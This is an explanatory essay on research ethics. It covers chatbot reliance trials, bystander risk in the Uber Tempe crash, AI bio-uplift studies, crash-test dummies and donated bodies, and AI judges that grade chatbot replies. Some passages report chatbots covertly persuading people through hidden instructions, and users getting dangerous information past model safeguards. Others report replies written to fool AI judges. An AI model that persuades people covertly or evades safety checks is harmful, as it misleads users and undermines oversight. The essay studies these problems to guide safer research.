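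Screening out people with recent suicidal thoughts or severe depression protects them, but it also excludes many of the people for whom the result matters most. A sensible compromise is to start with people at low risk and admit others, with a clinician watching, only if the first group suffers no serious harm. The Magdeburg robot researchers similarly tested arms and legs before more delicate parts of the body.

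A reliance trial also needs stopping rules fixed in advance, because someone who is becoming dependent is unlikely to ask to leave. A weekly questionnaire could flag a sharp rise in loneliness or hours of use from the person's own baseline. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of unaffected people each week, about 8 percent of them would get at least one false alarm over four weeks (1 − 0.98⁴). A flag should therefore prompt a call from a clinician instead of automatic removal, which could itself hurt someone who depends on the chatbot. An independent monitor should compare the groups halfway through and be able to withdraw a version that is clearly harming people.

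### Does debriefing undo a changed belief?

Telling people afterwards that they were deceived may not undo the effects of the deception. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. The researchers then explained that the scores had been fixed in advance. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than students who had received low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how a first impression can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited, largely removed the effect.

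Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase. This suggests that researchers should rebut the specific claims participants heard, not just tell them that they were in an experiment.

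Without a correction, the effect can last for weeks. In the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, the overall shift was 0.17 standard deviations while the hidden instructions were active and 0.10 three weeks later. By nine weeks it was too small to detect. The effect on one factual belief was more persistent, and for about eight weeks participants remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

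A debriefing can correct a belief about what scientists think, but it's less clear what it should do about an opinion on universal basic income. Someone who changed their mind after hearing a sound argument may now have a better-founded view, and pushing them back would be a second manipulation. The researchers owe participants the information they concealed, so that participants can decide again.

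Debriefing participants in the stealth experiment would have been fairly easy. The researchers had the conversation logs and software that identified the passages about UBI, so they could have shown each participant what the chatbot had said, explained why, and supplied the arguments it left out. They had also planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was so small. They could have used that survey after a debriefing to test whether opinions moved back.

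The Zurich researchers would have found debriefing much harder. They excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them, and an author who has deleted a post or left Reddit may be impossible to reach. Researchers who don't know whom a hidden test has affected can't promise to put things right afterward. A board that relies on debriefing to justify the deception should therefore ask for a list of the people who will be debriefed.

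## Who protects people who never agreed to take part?

Some studies endanger people the researchers will never meet, and American ethics boards have limited authority over those dangers. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

The commission that wrote the Belmont Report had proposed this limit in recommendations published in the Federal Register (1978). It wanted boards to weigh only the risks and benefits of conducting a study, but it gave little explanation for the limit. The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggests a reason in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007). Boards already find it hard to balance risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge, and leaving out effects on everyone else makes this easier. The limit also keeps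 boards out of science policy. Without it, a board could refuse a study of policing because its members feared what politicians would do with the results.

The commission added that such effects might still matter to an institution deciding whether to host the research, and that the board could advise the institution about them. The regulation keeps the limit but leaves out the board's advisory role, so nobody has the job of warning university officials about a long-range danger.

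Hausman also notices that under the rule, a board counts the importance of a finding in the study's favor but can't count the harm that the finding might do. An uplift study might show, for example, that AI makes novices five times as likely to produce a virus. The importance of that finding would help justify the risk of cuts and splashes to the volunteers. But the board couldn't consider that the same result might encourage someone to try to produce a virus, which could do far more harm than all the injuries in the laboratory.

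SACHRP, the federal committee that advises HHS on research ethics, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that review boards consider risks to outsiders when these are greater than minimal. Boards should look at how probable, serious and foreseeable the harm is, and at its "causal proximity", meaning how directly it follows from the research. If a volunteer in an infection study infects a relative, the harm is direct. In a study of aggression among the brothers of young offenders, stigma for the families is also direct, but a later policy that forces such families into prevention programs is too remote to count.

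By this standard, a pedestrian hit by a test car is well within a board's concern, provided that a board reviews the test at all. An attack by someone who has read about an uplift study is outside the board's concern, because the harm depends on a stranger's later decision. An attack by a former participant, using skills learned in the study, is harder to classify. Requiring causal proximity stops boards from speculating, but it also gives remote harms no weight, however large they are.

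### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the danger, but Uber had programmed it to wait a full second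 before braking hard, to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops. The operator had been watching a phone and looked up too late.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak operator supervision and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

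No research ethics board had to approve the test, because Uber was paying for it. Even if a federal grant had funded the test, Herzberg might not have counted as a human subject, because the engineers wanted information about the car.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, is among those who describe testing unfinished systems on public roads as an experiment on society. They argue that developers test there because they don't yet know how a system will behave around people, so people on those roads become part of the test without having agreed to it.

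A state tests learner drivers before it lets them drive alone, but Arizona required nothing comparable of Uber. That difference weakens the objection that pedestrians near a test car are no more research subjects than pedestrians near a learner driver. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had no testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Whether or not road testing is an "experiment", people in Tempe had less protection from Uber's test cars than people in San Francisco did.

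Some exposure of the public is unavoidable. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse, its developer would need roughly

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND published this calculation in 2016. Uber's cars had driven only a few million miles when Herzberg died. Since nobody can prove a car safe before it meets the public, developers should raise the risk in steps, as crash researchers do with volunteers. They could start on a closed track and then use quiet roads at low speed with two operators, moving on only when the results justify it.

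### Skills that participants take home

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 95 of the 153 novices succeeded at growing human cells, and nine completed all three core tasks. The novices could attempt each task as often as they liked. This practice made the trial informative, but it could, in principle, also help a participant who later wanted to hurt people.

If one person in 100,000 would ever try to make a biological weapon, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that 153 people chosen at random include such a person is about 1 in 650. The chance could be higher in a trial of this kind, which might attract people with bad intentions. But the training adds to the danger only if that person couldn't easily have learned the same skills elsewhere. Universities teach students to grow cells in ordinary courses, so the added risk from this trial was probably very small.

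The risk would be larger in a trial that coached novices until they could complete the whole sequence, or that kept recruiting new groups for each new model. Researchers can reduce it by enrolling people who are about to learn the techniques anyway, such as incoming biology students, although the results would then apply less well to complete beginners. They can also check applicants' identities. Screening for malicious intent is less promising, because almost everyone flagged would be innocent.

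A red-teamer who has spent a month getting a chatbot to give advice about weapons may leave with something more immediately useful, a method that works until the developer blocks it. A confidentiality agreement helps only if the person respects it. Fixing the weakness quickly is better protection because the method then stops working, though nobody can disable a laboratory technique this way.

### Should researchers publish uplift results?

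In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses from AI models, despite the models' safeguards. Developers and lawmakers need to know this, but attackers who read it also learn that it's worth trying to get such information.

The percentage probably helps attackers very little, since anyone can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot refuses their questions. A list of the prompts that worked, or a precise account of how participants got past a difficult laboratory step, would be more dangerous, so published uplift studies often leave out details of their methods, as Paskov and colleagues note.

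If a developer keeps a safety study secret, outsiders can't check the developer's assurance that a model is safe to release. Other teams may expose new volunteers to harm to answer a question that someone has already answered. Participants may also have joined because they wanted to contribute to public knowledge, so a consent form should warn them if the results might stay secret.

This decision is hard to make well after the results are in. In late 2011, a US government advisory board asked two journals to withhold the methods from papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full that year. By the time the board first intervened, the researchers had finished the experiments and discussed some of the findings with colleagues.

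Leaving the decision to each team creates another problem, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five teams independently obtain the same dangerous result, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. A careful team can't stop another team from publishing, so the teams need a shared rule or a common reviewer.

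Computer security offers a partial precedent. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish. An uplift team could similarly give developers time to strengthen their safeguards, and set a date in advance for reconsidering publication. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't recall it, and the team has to decide whether warning the public would do more good than helping an attacker would do harm.

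### Do bystanders have a right to refuse?

Much of the philosophical debate concerns people who might catch a disease from a research participant. Jonathan Kimmelman drew attention to such bystanders in 2005 by documenting how medical research can harm people outside the study. In 2006, David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued that the general duty not to cause harm requires ethics boards to protect bystanders, though they would limit this protection to people the research affects directly. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* sets a similar limit, asking researchers and boards to address the risks they can identify and prevent.

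Hausman agrees that bystanders need protection but thinks ethics boards are the wrong bodies to provide it, for four reasons. Deciding what risks the public should bear requires general policies, which boards can't make. Research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can also endanger bystanders, but these boards don't review it. Protecting bystanders may conflict with protecting participants. And because bystanders usually haven't consented and get nothing in return, they need stricter standards, which a board used to judging risks to volunteers might fail to apply.

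Hausman describes a case at the University of Wisconsin, where doctors wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The ethics board considered only the patient, but only after learning that others had been alerted to the wider risk. That division of labor is reasonable when someone else really is responsible for the wider risk. Hausman's reasons show that an ethics board shouldn't be the only protection for bystanders, but they don't justify the board staying silent about a risk that no other committee is reviewing.

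The three sides were still debating this when Kimmelman, Resnik and Hausman spoke at a workshop held by OHRP (2021), the HHS office responsible for research protections. Kimmelman defended bystander protections as good ethics and good policy, and Resnik proposed a framework that review boards could use.

Concern for bystanders helped hold up at least one study. In 2016, researchers proposed infecting healthy American volunteers with Zika virus to speed up work on a vaccine. Zika is usually mild in adults but can cause severe brain damage in a fetus. The potential funders convened an independent panel, which concluded in February 2017 that a trial would be premature (Palacios and Shah, 2019, *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*). The volunteers were to stay in a clinic for about two weeks, but by the highest estimates they might transmit the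 virus sexually for six months. The panel also doubted that the trial would speed up vaccine development, since other studies were already under way.

Both reasons later weakened. Researchers learned that most infected people could transmit the virus for only about 30 days, and the epidemic declined so far that an ordinary vaccine trial no longer looked feasible. By 2019, Palacios and Shah thought an infection trial could be clearly valuable, provided that independent reviewers approved a plan to protect bystanders. Waiting had made the study easier to justify, although it would have done harm if the epidemic had grown.

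Members of the panel argue more broadly in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) that existing regulation and oversight deal poorly with risks to bystanders. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Seema Shah says that "scattered protections" exist for some bystanders but there is no systematic way to protect them all. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that US standards set no specific limit on the risk to nonparticipants and don't require their consent. It cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's point that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral importance of participants and bystanders.

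In *Using, risking, and consent*, Alec Walen (2020) argues that researchers need consent less often from bystanders than from participants, because they use participants as a means of getting results but only put bystanders at risk. This reasoning fits the Zika trial, which could have succeeded without any bystanders. It fits road testing less well, because a developer takes a car into city traffic to see how it responds to pedestrians and could not get that information from an empty street.

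A practical objection to giving bystanders a right to refuse is that no project could get everyone's consent. If each of Tempe's nearly 200,000 residents had a veto, a single refusal would end all testing there, and the same principle would probably keep buses off the roads. In an uplift study, anyone in the world could be at risk.

One approach is to remove most of the risk to outsiders so that their consent isn't needed. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes how strict isolation and biosafety procedures can reduce that risk to nearly zero, although isolation is a heavy burden on participants.

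In *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* (2019), Nir Eyal proposes a more modest standard for cases where ethicists can't agree on what bystanders are owed. A precaution is required if it protects bystanders substantially, imposes little burden and violates nobody else's rights. The studies ask people with HIV to stop their treatment for a time, which could put their sexual partners at risk. Eyal would exclude volunteers whose partners reject both condoms and preventive drugs. Researchers would offer those drugs to steady partners who know about the study, and help anyone who becomes infected get treatment. Eyal would also let steady partners veto a volunteer's participation, since early trials are small enough for this to be practical. Researchers usually can't contact casual partners, so Eyal relies on other precautions for them.

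The same approach would have helped in Tempe, and it didn't require pedestrians' consent. Uber could have kept two people in each car, watched its operators for signs of distraction, and left Volvo's braking active. Leaving the braking active took some engineering to stop it and Uber's own driving system from interfering with each other, but Uber managed this after the crash.

Some risk remains even after a company takes inexpensive precautions. Hausman would let representative institutions decide whether to authorize it, so that the people at risk have some say. Arizona's elected governor welcomed Uber's cars, which is a form of public consent, but that consent was poorly informed if nobody outside the company had examined its safety plan. Negligence law also requires reasonable care on the road, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death. A settlement can deter other companies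 from being careless, but this one could not protect Herzberg because it followed her death.

### Committees that could fill the gap

Four kinds of committee already do part of this work for research, though none of them would have reviewed Uber's tests.

| Committee | Independence | Power to stop a study | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee | At least two members from outside the institution | Strong, for the biological work it covers | Institutions must post the minutes |
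| Dual-use review | The institution's own reviewers, then the federal funder | Strong, where federal money is involved | Mostly confidential |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | University colleagues from several fields | Can hold up certain grants | Overall results published, individual reviews private |
| Advisory board chosen by the researchers | Depends on whom they choose | Only what they agree to | Up to the researchers |

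Biosafety committees exist to stop dangerous organisms from harming laboratory staff or the public. National Institutes of Health guidelines require each committee to have at least five members, including two with no tie to the institution who represent the surrounding community. Since June 2025, institutions covered by the guidelines have had to post their committees' minutes. These committees can also help an ethics board. *A Review of Clinical Trials Involving Genetically Modified Bacteria* describes how they advise on whether participants might shed a modified microbe at home and what the consent form should explain about it. Of the four arrangements, this one protects best against an organism physically escaping, but the committees have no particular authority over what participants learn or what researchers publish.

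Dual-use research policy does address the misuse of life-science research that someone could directly apply to cause serious harm, but US rules on such research have been unsettled since May 2025. Under a 2024 White House policy, scientists must identify federally funded work on listed pathogens and toxins that could have certain dangerous results, such as making a disease easier to spread. A committee at their institution then reviews the work, and the funding agency must approve a plan to reduce the risk. The day before this policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The office missed that deadline, and institutions were still subject to the 2024 policy at the start of 2026. Under the order, violators can also lose eligibility for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

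This gives reviewers real power over a university that depends on federal money. But the 2024 policy and the order both define their scope mainly by the organism and what the experiment might do to it. An uplift trial uses harmless organisms, so it falls outside the policy even though the study is about misuse. The 2024 policy encourages but doesn't require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A privately funded trial can fall outside the policy because of both its funding and the organisms it uses.

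Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review largely because ethics boards are not supposed to consider long-range effects on society. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants at the university must describe how their project could harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of faculty from different fields comments on the plan and may ask for changes. The researchers don't get the money until they complete the process.

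In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford reported on its first year. The panel had reviewed 41 proposals, and its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, dual use and the representation of different groups in data. Of the surveyed researchers who had been through the process, 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. These results are encouraging, since researchers might have resented the review, but the respondents were judging a process that controlled their funding, and the survey had no comparison group. Nobody knows whether the changes prevented any harm, and this may be impossible to measure for risks so rare and remote.

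The panel's power comes from the grant, so a Stanford team with other funding can avoid review. The panel's members are also colleagues of the people they review. A foundation or government agency that funds uplift studies could adopt the same method and appoint reviewers from outside the applicants' institution. Reviewers would then not be judging their colleagues, and fewer teams could avoid review.

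Without such a funder, researchers can set up their own board, as Hong and colleagues did. This is often the only way to get specialist advice on a privately funded study. Researchers have good reason to choose members who know the subject, but they also have a reason to choose members who will let the study go ahead. To be more than advisers, the members need written authority to stop recruitment or delay publication, granted before anyone knows the results, and the right to state publicly that they objected. The team should also publish the board's terms, its members' financial interests and a summary of its decisions.

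## When can a dummy, a donated body or a computer model replace the person?

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is checking the neck of a new female crash dummy by repeating the sled tests that the Navy once ran on sailors in New Orleans. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers have also run the same tests on donated bodies and will simulate the tests on a computer. Researchers therefore still rely partly on data from young men tested decades ago to judge whether a dummy meant to protect women moves like a living person.

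A substitute is useful only if it responds as a person would, a quality called biofidelity, and researchers can learn whether it does only by comparing it with people. After that, they can repeat a test hundreds of times without hurting anyone. But the comparison holds only for the speeds, bodies and tasks they tried, and beyond those they are guessing until they have new human data. An ethics committee that asks whether a study could use a substitute should also ask what the substitute has been checked against.

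### What a donated body shows

Wayne State University in Detroit began crash research on donated bodies in 1939. Researchers attach sensors to the body, put it through a crash, then scan and dissect it to find broken bones and torn ligaments. They use donated bodies because no living volunteer could take part in such a test and a dummy has no ligaments.

PRI (2014) interviewed Francisco López Valdés, lead engineer at TESSA, a Spanish crash laboratory, about a seat belt he had helped test in Virginia. The belt did extremely well in tests with dummies. When the team repeated the tests with donated bodies, it protected the chest but not the pelvis, and the manufacturer corrected the design before selling it. This is one engineer's recollection, but *The ethics, applications, and contributions of cadaver testing in injury prevention research* (López Valdés, Mascareñas Brito and colleagues, 2024)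 reviews similar cases from airbag studies, in which tests on bodies revealed injury mechanisms that tests on dummies had missed.

A dead body has no muscle tone, so it can't hold up its head. Albert King of Wayne State told PRI that researchers sometimes hold the head up with masking tape, which breaks when the crash starts. In gentle sled tests, a relaxed volunteer moves forward about as far as a donated body does, except at the head. A volunteer who braces moves much less. A body is therefore a fair substitute for someone taken by surprise in a violent crash, but a poor one for a driver who sees the collision coming.

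The age of donated bodies is also a problem, because most donors die old and old bones break more easily. If engineers combine the breaking point of a 70-year-old's neck with the movements of a 25-year-old volunteer, the result doesn't describe a person of either age.

### Who may consent for the dead?

The Common Rule protects only living people, but NHTSA requires a review board to approve the tests it funds on dead bodies. Two disputes arose in Europe when consent was unclear or the public learned of the work from a newspaper.

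In November 1993, German newspapers reported that Heidelberg University had used more than 200 bodies in crash tests since 1972. *Bodies of Evidence* (Fedarko, 1993) reports that eight were children's. The Los Angeles Times' *Auto Safety Crash Testing Ignites Furor* reports that the university admitted to using at least six children's bodies. Researchers had fitted the bodies with sensors, strapped them into cars and crashed them at about 30 miles per hour. The researchers bandaged the faces so they would not have to look into the eyes afterward.

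A Vatican theologian said there was "no moral justification" for the tests. ADAC, Germany's largest automobile club, said that researchers should use dummies instead of children's bodies. But dummies are designed using data from human bodies, and Rainer Mattern, who directed the university's institute, replied that his team needed the bodies to confirm that dummy tests were accurate. Without data from children, engineers have to scale down data from adults and can't confirm that the result is right.

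The university said the parents had agreed in every case and that it had used no child's body since 1989. The state government demanded proof. Fedarko reports that parents were appalled when researchers first asked, but almost all agreed after learning that the data would help build dummies. This is some evidence that their consent was real. But parents who have just lost a child are in no condition to resist a persuasive scientist, so someone with no stake in the research should ask them and accept a first refusal.

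In the United States, an NHTSA official told the Los Angeles Times that such tests raised no ethical problems because all the bodies were donations to medical science. The official also said that the University of Virginia called families to tell them how it was using a body, and that American researchers never used children's bodies. This defense is inadequate because someone who leaves a body to "medical science" may picture students learning anatomy, not a sled test that a carmaker helps pay for. Calling the family is considerate, but it can't replace asking the donor.

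The tests at the Technical University in Graz, Austria, were much gentler. Between 1994 and 2003, researchers drove 20 bodies around a track and stopped them sharply from about 14 kilometers per hour to see how the vertebrae moved. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after church leaders complained. The ethics commission of the medical university that supplied the bodies saw nothing wrong with the tests, as long as the families had approved. But a university spokesperson said it was unclear whether they had, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Use of crash-test corpses defended* (2005).

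Austrian law lets doctors remove organs from the dead unless the person has objected. It would be a stretch to infer consent to a crash test from this, because someone who never objected to donating a kidney to a dying patient might still have objected to being strapped into a car. The low speed doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers owed these people respect for their wishes and could have failed in that without damaging their bodies.

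TESSA did better when it opened its own morgue. BIO-ADVANCE, the project that set up the procedure, arranged for donors or their relatives to be asked specifically about research on injury prevention. An oversight committee of ethicists and members from government, universities, industry and donor programs approved the protocol in September 2013. Some people wanted their bodies used in exactly this way, including a retired official who had worked in road safety all his life and thought it a fitting end to his career.

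López Valdés and colleagues wrote guidelines for the field on behalf of IRCOBI, an international council of injury researchers. Their five recommendations include informed consent, from the donor or the next of kin, and approval by an independent committee. They found that such committees customarily ask whether a dummy or computer model could be used instead, but found no law written specifically for this research. The guidelines come from people who run these laboratories, and a laboratory can ignore them. IRCOBI, which holds one of the field's main conferences, could enforce them by refusing to publish tests that don't comply.

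### Whose bodies are in the data?

In *The Lack of Sex, Age, and Anthropometric Diversity in Neck Biomechanical Data* (2021), Booth, Cripton and Siegmund collected every usable record they could find of how the human neck moves in an impact. The records covered 5,431 impacts on 999 volunteers and 110 donated bodies. The table compares those tests with the people the research is meant to protect.

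| | Share male | Median age | Median weight of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on volunteers | 66% | 26 | 65 kg |
| Tests on donated bodies | 84% | 65 | 54 kg |
| Americans with neck injuries from crashes | 48% | 31 | 64 kg |
| Americans killed in crashes | 70% | 39 | Not recorded |
| US population | 49% | 38 | 70 kg |

Only about 30 of some 200 cadaver tests used a woman's body. Those women were unusually light, and the youngest was 46. Booth and colleagues found no tests on girls under 18, living or dead, and no volunteer older than 65. Heavy people are also scarce in the tests.

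A study can include more of one sex if that sex is more often injured. Men make up 63 percent of people with serious neck injuries, so a study of broken necks could reasonably use more men's bodies than women's, though not five times as many. Whiplash is better studied in volunteers because dissection reveals little of the injury. Women have about twice men's risk of whiplash in low-speed rear impacts, so Booth and colleagues suggest that these studies recruit more women than men.

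Research ethicists usually worry about placing too much risk on a vulnerable group. In crash research, the harm came from leaving people out, because the tests that gave volunteers bruises and stiff necks led to protection that fits some passengers better than others. Using older volunteers is harder to justify because the same jolt is more dangerous for them, so donated bodies are the better source of data. NHTSA is now collecting data from the donated bodies of women over 70 and women with obesity.

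### What a dummy can measure

A dummy's sensors record about 150 values thousands of times a second, and the dummy can be used again the same day. But a dummy can't be injured, so engineers need an injury curve to convert a measured force or deflection into a probability of injury, such as broken ribs. They build the curve from matched pairs of tests, in which a donated body and the dummy go through the same crash.

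For decades, the dummies used in safety tests were based mainly on a midsize man. Engineers scaled that design down to represent a small woman, and scaled it again for children. NHTSA's new dummy, the THOR-05F, has a shape based on women's bodies and represents a woman smaller than about 95 percent of women. A dummy's biofidelity score measures roughly how far its response is from the average human response, relative to how much people vary, so lower is better. Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA’s THOR-05F Development Update*, report a score of 1.21 for the THOR-05F, compared with 2.66 for the older small female dummy. The chest improved most, from 4.25 to 1.50.

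These scores are only as reliable as the human data behind them. For the upper chest, Hutter and colleagues compared the dummy with six small women's bodies. For the lower chest, they used results from seven midsize men's bodies, scaled to a small woman. The dummy's best result, 0.48 for how far the lower chest compresses, therefore shows close agreement with scaled data from men.

Making a dummy tougher can also make it less realistic. The 2018 version had a slightly more lifelike chest, scoring 1.4 on a scale where lower is better, but a severe test in the rear seat bent its ribs and broke its sensors. The engineers strengthened it and accepted a score of 1.5. They then ran 570 tests at four laboratories, and the results varied by less than 10 percent. That consistency matters for comparing cars fairly, but consistent results can still be wrong.

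NHTSA released the design in November 2025, so carmakers can buy the dummy and try it. As of January 2026, the agency was still running full-body sled tests and working on the injury criteria. The US Department of Transportation says the dummy can't be used officially until there is a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reports that the dummy is not expected in new-car safety tests until 2027 or 2028.

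The old dummies are probably not the only reason men and women fare differently in crashes. NHTSA's *Biomechanics* puts women's extra risk of death in a comparable crash at 18.3 percent in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, but at 6.3 percent, give or take 5.4 points, in cars from 2010 to 2020. The gap narrowed before any car had to pass a test with the new dummy, probably in part because belts and airbags improved. Women still have higher odds than men of many moderate or worse injuries in frontal crashes, especially to the legs.

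The THOR-05F also does not represent most women, who are taller than it is but shorter than the midsize man. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Linder, Kullgren and Svensson, 2026) describes tests of two car seats, one from a Saab and one from an Audi, that had protected men and women differently in real crashes. The tests used dummies of an average woman and an average man. At 16 kilometers per hour, the two dummies moved noticeably differently, so a good result with one does not guarantee a good result with the other. NHTSA has not decided whether it needs an average-sized female dummy for frontal crashes.

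### The child dummy and the children

In 2010, Thomas Seacrist and colleagues used the sled tests on boys in Philadelphia to check the dummy that represents a six-year-old, comparing it with boys of about the same size. The base of the boys' necks moved forward about 15 centimeters, but the dummy's moved only 11, probably because its upper spine is too stiff. A real child's head may therefore come closer to the front seat than the dummy's does. The boys accepted a small risk, which let researchers find an error that more dummy tests alone would not have revealed.

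Some questions can be answered with even milder tests on children. NHTSA found too little data on children's shoulders to judge whether a child dummy's shoulder was realistic, so its researchers tested child volunteers with slow, steady loads instead of impacts. In Sweden, children rode in a Volvo on a closed track while a professional driver braked and steered hard. A parent came along, and either the parent or the child could stop the test at any time. *Evaluation of 6 and 10 Year-Old Child Human Body Models* used recordings of these rides to check computer models of children. Many children have already felt hard braking on ordinary car trips, so the track test is much closer to daily life than a bumper car is.

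Human test data for children are lacking at speeds that kill. Volunteers can't be tested at those speeds and few parents donate a child's body, so researchers have had to rely partly on injury data from pigs. A committee that refuses all research on children's donated bodies may be right to do so, but it is accepting the resulting uncertainty on behalf of living children.

### Bodies on a computer

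A computer body model represents a person as a mesh of small elements, each with the stiffness of bone, muscle or fat, and calculates how they push on one another in a crash. Unlike a dummy, it can include organs that tear and muscles that tense. Engineers can also change it easily. NHTSA-funded researchers used CT scans to vary the shape of the rib cage and pelvis, then ran the same crash on each version. Doing this with donated bodies would take hundreds of donors.

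A computer model still needs data from people: scans and tissue tests to build it, and measurements of human movement to check it. *Finite element human body models with active reflexive muscles* compared male and female whiplash models with sled tests on volunteers. In one series, 12 men and 8 women underwent rear impacts of 8 to 10 kilometers per hour. The researchers used data from a second series, of four men and two women, both to tune the models and to judge them. This is understandable when data are scarce, but a model will naturally perform well on the results it was tuned to match, so the first series is the fairer test.

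Modelers also can't assume that resizing a model is enough to represent a different body. Booth and colleagues mention a comparison in which a widely used model of people with obesity agreed poorly with tests on donated bodies. The model may have been wrong about how soft tissue moves under a belt, which is hard to judge from the outside. Models are most trustworthy for estimating cases that fall between ones researchers have measured, such as a man of 80 kilograms when they have data for 70 and 90. They are least trustworthy for loads and bodies that nobody has tested, which is where an ethics committee would most like to use them.

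### Pig feet and springs

Robot researchers wouldn't use volunteers to find out when a sharp tool such as a screwdriver breaks the skin. Kirschner and colleagues instead swung pointed and edged objects at pig feet, which resemble human hands in some ways. Dead tissue can show cuts and fractures, but it doesn't bruise as living tissue does because it has no circulation.

An engineer checking a finished workstation lets the robot strike a device containing a spring, a rubber pad and sensors, so no employee has to put a hand in the robot's path. The spring represents a body part. Under ISO/TS 15066, its stiffness is 75 newtons per millimeter for a hand and 10 for the abdomen, which gives way more easily.

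The device measures only what the robot does. The limit used to judge whether the result is safe came from volunteers. Even a perfectly accurate device can't correct an error in that limit, such as the one suspected in the Mainz pressures.

### Letting a model read the threats

A developer can replace a human rater with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". It can also use an AI judge, a language model with written instructions for grading replies. Both could spare people much distress, but some people still have to read the material, because the developer checks whether these tools work by comparing their labels with human ones.

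How closely a language model's judgments match people's depends heavily on the task. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better 85 percent of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But in a 2025 paper, Anna Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on 20 sets of human judgments and found that agreement varied greatly from one set to the next, so a model that judges grammar reliably may not be reliable for judging threats.

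Overall agreement with people can also be misleading. If 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 99 percent of the time but misses all 100 harmful ones. The important figure is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels safe. Francisco Eiras and colleagues showed in 2025 that changing only the style of the replies could raise this share by up to 24 percentage points, and that replies written to deceive the judge could fool some judges every time. Developers have since replaced those judges, but each new one needs the same test.

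### When the experts disagree

The comparison fails if people don't agree on the right answer. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They often disagreed, most of all about the riskiest cases, such as suicidal users. The researchers interviewed them and traced the disagreements to their training. Some put immediate safety first, some worried more about keeping the person engaged, and others gave more weight to culture.

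Developers usually average such ratings. Suppose two psychiatrists give a reply 1 out of 5 and the third gives it 5. The average is 2.3, and a judge trained to predict that score learns a standard that none of the three holds. Adding more experts doesn't solve this. When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers again split almost evenly.

Kiana Jafari, who led the study, wants developers to preserve the disagreement and treat it as a sign that a case needs more human attention. That is sensible, but it limits how many people an AI judge can protect from this material. If the judge takes over the cases on which people agree, human raters are still left with the conversations about suicide and self-harm, which are probably among the hardest to read.

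### How much still reaches people?

A filter can greatly reduce raters' work without reducing their distress much. Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 replies, of which 200 are abusive, and a classifier flags 400 for people to check, including 180 of the abusive ones. The raters now read 9,600 fewer replies but only 20 fewer abusive ones, and the share of abuse in what they read rises from 2 percent to 45 percent.

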